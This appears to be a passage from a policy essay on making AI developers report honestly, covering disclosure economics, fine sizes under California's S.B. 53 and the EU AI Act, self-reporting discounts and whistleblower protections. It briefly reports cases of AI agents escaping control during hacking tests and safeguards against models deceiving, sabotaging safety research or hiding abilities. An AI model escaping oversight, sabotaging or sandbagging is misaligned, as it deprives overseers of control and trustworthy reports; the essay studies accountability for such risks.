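Much of a review is factual, though, and a second team can check that part. It can recount the survey answers, rerun a sample of the tests, and confirm that the first team read the documents it lists. The miscounted answer in Anthropic's survey was an error of this kind. To test the judgement itself, a regulator could give two teams the same evidence and have them write their conclusions before they talk to each other. If they disagree widely, the regulator knows that the evidence does not settle the question, whatever the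 developer reports.

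## Penalties, protections and the incentive to report honestly

Every reviewer relies to some extent on information from the developer, so reviewers need to know when a developer benefits from telling the truth. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, and their answer depends mainly on whether the recipient can check the information.

### Claims that nobody can check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses what economists now call cheap talk, in which one side knows something the other has to act on, and lying carries no direct penalty. It shows that such talk can still be informative if the two sides want similar things, but becomes vaguer as their interests diverge and eventually conveys nothing.

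Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The overseer wants restrictions that match the danger, while the developer wants restrictions suited to a model 10 points safer. If the overseer believed the exact figure the developer reported, a developer whose model was at 60 would report 50, so the overseer can't trust exact figures.

Two labels can still work if "low" covers anything up to 70 and "high" covers anything above. The overseer responds to each label with restrictions for the middle of its range, 35 or 85. A developer at 72 would like restrictions set at 62, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it honestly says "high". A third label would not work, because some developers would gain by misusing it. If the developer wanted restrictions 25 points too lenient, even two labels would fail.

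When an overseer can't check anything, labels such as "very low" and "low" may therefore be about as precise a judgement as it should believe. Asking for a percentage helps only if the overseer can examine the reasoning behind it or score it later against what happened.

### When silence should count as bad news

Test results differ from unverifiable claims because a developer can withhold them but can't safely fabricate them if an outsider might rerun the tests. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under these conditions, self-interest should lead whoever holds the information to disclose nearly all of it.

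Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and nobody has to publish. If the overseer assumes a silent developer scores 50, the average, every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The silent ones then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until only the worst have no reason to publish.

The argument fails if the overseer doesn't know whether the developer has a result to publish. Ronald Dye analysed this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that 750 out of 1,000 developers ran a test and 250 did not. Developers with scores below 33 now stay silent. There are 250 of them, with an average score of about 17, and the overseer can't distinguish them from the 250 that ran no test, whose models would average 50. The silent developers together average about 33, so one with a score of 30 looks better by saying nothing.

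If q is the chance that a developer ran the test, the cut-off as a fraction of the scale is

(√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q.

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Scores it can profitably hide |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 75% | Below 33 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 99% | Below 9 |

Even an overseer who is 99% sure that a test took place will miss the worst results, which matter most for safety.

Real readers are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when the guess was accurate. The first player could not lie, and both players knew the first had seen the number.

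In theory, every player has a reason to show their number unless it is a 1. In practice, players often hid other low numbers too, and they benefited because the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. When the players learned the true number after every round, their behaviour moved closer to the theory. Regulators know more about their subject than players in a laboratory, but they seldom find out what a company withheld, so they get little of the feedback that helped the players.

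### Registering tests before running them

An overseer can deal with Dye's problem by having developers register each important test before they run it. The entry would state the model version, the test, how hard the developer will try to draw out the ability being tested, the result that would count as crossing a threshold, and the date the result is due. If the result never arrives, the overseer knows that the developer is probably hiding something.

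In medicine, a list of this kind revealed selective publication. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the records of 74 trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared successful, although the agency considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

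California's reporting duty leaves room for the same kind of selection. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it conducted of a new model under its own framework. A developer could first run a test informally, then include it in the official assessment only if the result was good. Registration would not stop this unless someone could also search the company's computing logs for unregistered runs.

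A duty to report results can also discourage testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a seller who must reveal every test result may prefer not to test. California requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that does fewer assessments has less to report. A register therefore needs a minimum list of tests that every developer must run.

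### What a fine has to cost

Suppose a developer gains $50 million by hiding a bad result, because it can release its model on time. If overseers find out one time in ten, a fine of F costs the developer 0.1 × F on average. Concealment stops paying only if

0.1 × F > $50 million, so F > $500 million.

The EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. S.B. 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

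| Law | Largest fine | Average cost of hiding the result |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| S.B. 53, 100 violations | $100 million | $10 million |
| EU, company with $5 billion turnover | $150 million | $15 million |
| EU, company with $20 billion turnover | $600 million | $60 million |

Only the last fine is large enough to deter this concealment. The EU maximum would be large enough only for a company with turnover above about $16.7 billion. In California, the fine for one violation would be too small even if the state caught the developer every time, because the developer would pay $1 million and keep $50 million. According to *SB 53*, the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while narrowing the bill. A $10 million fine would also have been too small.

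If a court also took back the $50 million profit, the fine would still have to exceed $450 million, because the developer would keep the profit the nine times in ten that it wasn't caught. Better detection is more effective. If overseers found half of all concealed results, a fine just above $100 million would be enough on its own.

A company caught hiding a danger may also lose customers and face lawsuits, which could cost it more than any fine. But these losses discourage concealment only to the extent that they exceed what the company would have lost by reporting honestly, since customers who leave because the model is unsafe would have left after an honest report too.

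### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed a cheaper way to get honest reports, which is to charge people who report their own violations slightly less than they would pay on average if they stayed silent.

Suppose a developer has skipped a safeguard that its framework requires. The fine is $500 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, so silence costs $50 million on average. If the law reduces the fine to $49 million for a prompt confession, confessing costs less than staying silent. A developer still deciding whether to skip the safeguard faces almost the same expected cost as it would without the discount, so the discount barely weakens deterrence. The overseer saves the cost of an investigation and can have the safeguard restored sooner.

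With full immunity, a developer could break the rule and escape any penalty by confessing, which is why protections for near misses need conditions. But a small discount may not be enough to encourage confession, because confessing can also lead to lawsuits and criminal inquiries. A developer that thinks its chance of being caught is only 5% would rather stay silent than confess and face a penalty above $25 million.

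The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a version of this approach. Under its audit policy of 2000, a company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and promptly fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rule.

S.B. 53 has no discount for self-reporting. Because it ties the fine to the severity of the violation, the attorney general can still ask for less when a company reports itself, but a developer can't rely on that in advance. The low maximum fine also leaves little room for a discount. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, a company that stays silent pays $100,000 on average, so a larger fine for self-reporting would discourage it from coming forward.

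### False statements and honest mistakes

S.B. 53 bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

The developer has to meet both conditions, good faith and reasonableness. If it sincerely believes that its model is harmless but has hardly tested it, it acted in good faith but not reasonably. If it publishes a plausible reassurance that its own tests contradict, it did not act in good faith. A developer that tested carefully, reported its doubts and turned out to be wrong should be safe from penalties.

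American securities law suggests how a court might treat the phrase "we believe". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But the opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe the risk is very low" could mislead readers if the company had barely investigated the risk. The decision does not bind a court interpreting S.B. 53, but the problem is similar.

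Other rules treat honest mistakes differently:

| Rule | Honest and careful, but wrong | Honest but careless |
|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53's ban on false statements | No penalty | Up to $1 million |
| EU fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission | No fine | Fine possible, because negligence is enough |
| US perjury law, and the law against lying to Congress | No crime | No crime, because the speaker believed the statement |
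| California's Unfair Competition Law | Liability possible, because the state need not prove intent | Liability possible |

Perjury law also leaves many evasive answers unpunished. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but he had also had a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the lawyer should have noticed that he had not answered the question and asked again. A legislator who gets a true but irrelevant answer about a model likewise has to notice and ask again.

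British MPs have weaker remedies in practice. In 2016 the House of Commons found that two former newspaper executives had misled one of its committees. It formally admonished them and imposed no other penalty.

Strict rules on false statements could lead companies to say less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argued that a company may find it safest not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, said that consumers could use the required disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over deceptive practices.

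These concerns are reasonable, but S.B. 53 limits how much a large developer can leave out by requiring it to publish its framework and summaries of its assessments. The good-faith exception also gives developers a reason to keep a dated record of their evidence and doubts, since the record would help to prove that a statement was reasonable. The danger is greater for everything the law doesn't require, such as interviews, blog posts and the probability of a catastrophe. Legislators could reduce it by requiring developers to give a probability range, and by stating that a range given with its reasoning counts as reasonable unless the developer hid contrary evidence.

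The law bans every frontier developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its section on fines covers only large ones. The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so a large developer that breaks its own framework because of an honest misreading can still face a fine.

### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

The second quirk could matter in the first public allegation under the law. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

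OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that, according to the company, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that the model lacked this autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

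The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier and weaker model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored S.B. 53, did not find the framework ambiguous at all.

If the case went to court, the good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statement that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It would not protect the release if the court decided that the framework required the safeguards regardless of autonomy. The court would also have to decide whether the system card explained the framework's existing rule or changed it. If it changed the rule, S.B. 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

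The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine under S.B. 53 had become public by 4 December 2026. Other developers still don't know whether ambiguity in a framework counts against the company that wrote it. If it doesn't, they have another reason to write vague frameworks.

### The states' response to the Hugging Face breach

State prosecutors have acted more forcefully on the Hugging Face breach, mostly under older laws. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including any complaints or recommendations about safeguards for testing. They asked it to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show how to run them safely. They also demanded that it not retaliate against anyone at the company for protected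 whistleblowing.

California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November, and the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not S.B. 53.

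Much of the case concerns OpenAI's public statements about its safety. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it ran risky tests under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI company has found. The company said it had published detailed reports on the breach and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

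Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). At that rate, the fine in the earlier example would take 200,000 violations. That is possible because courts can count each misleading communication separately, though OpenAI's total would depend on how the court counted. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

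The suit also gives other companies mixed incentives to be candid. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta put that admission in the complaint and repeated the figure in the statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A company lawyer could conclude that it is safer to admit less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and says that nobody knows the true extent of its violations because it has not been transparent. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The incentive to be candid would be clearer if a judge lowered the penalty because of the admission.

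Florida had gone further in one respect by suing Altman personally as well as OpenAI. The suit, announced in June in the Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), alleges that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

A developer can make a careful judgement and still have a disaster, while a reckless developer can avoid one by luck. An overseer can judge developers by outcome, which means looking at what happened, or by process, which means looking at how they reached their decisions.

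Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared the two in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017). They randomly divided more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament into four groups. One group had to answer for its accuracy, a second for the quality of its reasoning, a third for both, and a control group for neither.

The groups held accountable for accuracy, for reasoning and for both all forecast better than the control group. The accuracy group forecast better than the reasoning group, and the gap grew over time. But the reasoning group was better at sharing what they knew, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. The group accountable for both was more accurate than the reasoning group and better at sharing knowledge than the accuracy group.

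The experiment supports judging AI developers' forecasts by outcomes where there are many outcomes to check, as with forecasts about filters, test scores and suspended accounts. It is much weaker evidence about how to judge forecasts of catastrophes, because its forecasters soon learned whether they had been right. Written reasoning also matters more in developers' reports than it did in the tournament, because overseers and other companies can learn from it before anything goes wrong.

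The developer of the invented version 2.1 put the chance of a catastrophic attack within six months at 0.3% to 2%. If such an attack happened, it would not by itself show that the judgement was bad, but people might think so. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988) that people rate the same medical decision as worse when they learn that the patient died.

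But the attack is also real evidence about the estimate. Suppose the overseer had been 90% confident that the risk was about 1%, and had thought there was a 10% chance that it was really 20%. After the attack, the chance that the risk was really 20% is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 69%.

The overseer should therefore trust the developer's next estimate much less and should probably restrict the model at once. It can take both steps without finding that the developer did anything wrong.

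Punishment should depend on what the developer knew and did before the release. Two of the developer's nine reviewers had wanted to test whether the system could link attackers' accounts. If the attackers used several accounts, the overseer should ask why the developer released the model without that test. If they used a method that nobody inside or outside the developer had thought of, a fine would mostly lead developers to write down fewer doubts.

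A law could also make the developer pay compensation for the damage even if it was careful, since it chose to take the risk and expected to profit. Such a rule would give developers a reason to reduce dangers that no regulator can see. It would work less well for the largest disasters, where the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

### Named executives

Shareholders pay for a fine on a company, and the executive who approved the release may lose nothing. Britain tried to fix this in banking after the 2008 crisis, when a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

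Since March 2016, British regulators have had to approve a bank's senior managers before they start, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager, but they must first prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

The case most like an AI release involved TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer at the time, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB obtained enough evidence that its main supplier was ready. The regulator judged the steps he took before the launch, although it might never have looked into them if the launch had gone well.

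S.B. 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance, but its fines apply only to the company. A rule that made one named executive responsible for each safety judgement would give the executive who signed the judgement on version 2.1 a personal reason to ask about the untested account-linking system and to keep a record of the answer.

Personal liability could also make executives reluctant to receive bad news in writing. The British standard partly deals with this, because an executive who never asked for the evidence has not taken reasonable steps. The regime's effect on banks is hard to measure, since regulators have completed few cases against individuals. An AI version should also apply to the person who had the power to stop the release, or companies will name a junior employee to take the blame.

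In 2018 British regulators also fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower who had written an anonymous letter to the bank about a colleague.

### Which employees can speak up

Employees can reveal a test result that the developer never registered, or a doubt that managers removed from a report. Their legal protection depends on their job and where they work.

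| Person | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Employee in California responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of S.B. 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company |
| Any other employee in California | A violation of S.B. 53 or another law | A government agency, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem |
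| Contractor in California | Nothing under S.B. 53 | – |
| Worker with a contract under EU law | A violation of the EU AI Act | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public |

The protection in the second row comes from California's general labour law and, as Kodama and Chen point out, covers every employee in the state. But an engineer outside the safety team who sees a serious danger that breaks no law has no protection under either rule. Legislators removed contractors from the bill late in the process, although contractors may handle the same models as employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

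The list of recipients is short too. It leaves out journalists and external reviewers, so S.B. 53 does not protect an employee who takes a concern to an embedded evaluator. It also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' reports. The general labour law would protect an employee's report to that office, but only if it concerned a violation of law.

Employees whom the law does cover get strong protection. They can sue the developer, as National Law Review notes, whereas only the attorney general can sue over a false report. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak when it decides whether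 to do so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Directors or officers accused in a report do not receive it.

In the EU, the Whistleblowing Directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as current employees. A person can go public and keep their protection if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Office has an online tool for receiving reports.

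Many of the people who know most about leading models work in the United States under American contracts, so the directive doesn't help them. The EU's Code of Practice may cover more of them. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person learned the information through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. On a plain reading, this includes a contractor in San Francisco. But the Code is voluntary, and a contractor who lost work after making a report might be unable to enforce the promise in any court.

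Better protection would also make smaller fines effective. If whistleblowers raised the chance of discovering the hidden test result from 10% to 40%, the fine needed to deter concealment would fall from $500 million to $125 million. Some American laws also provide rewards for whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. S.B. 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of its maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, far less than an employee of a leading AI company could lose in shares.

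From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must report to the Legislature every year, without names, on disclosures by covered employees. A low number of disclosures could mean that employees had few concerns or that they were afraid to report them.
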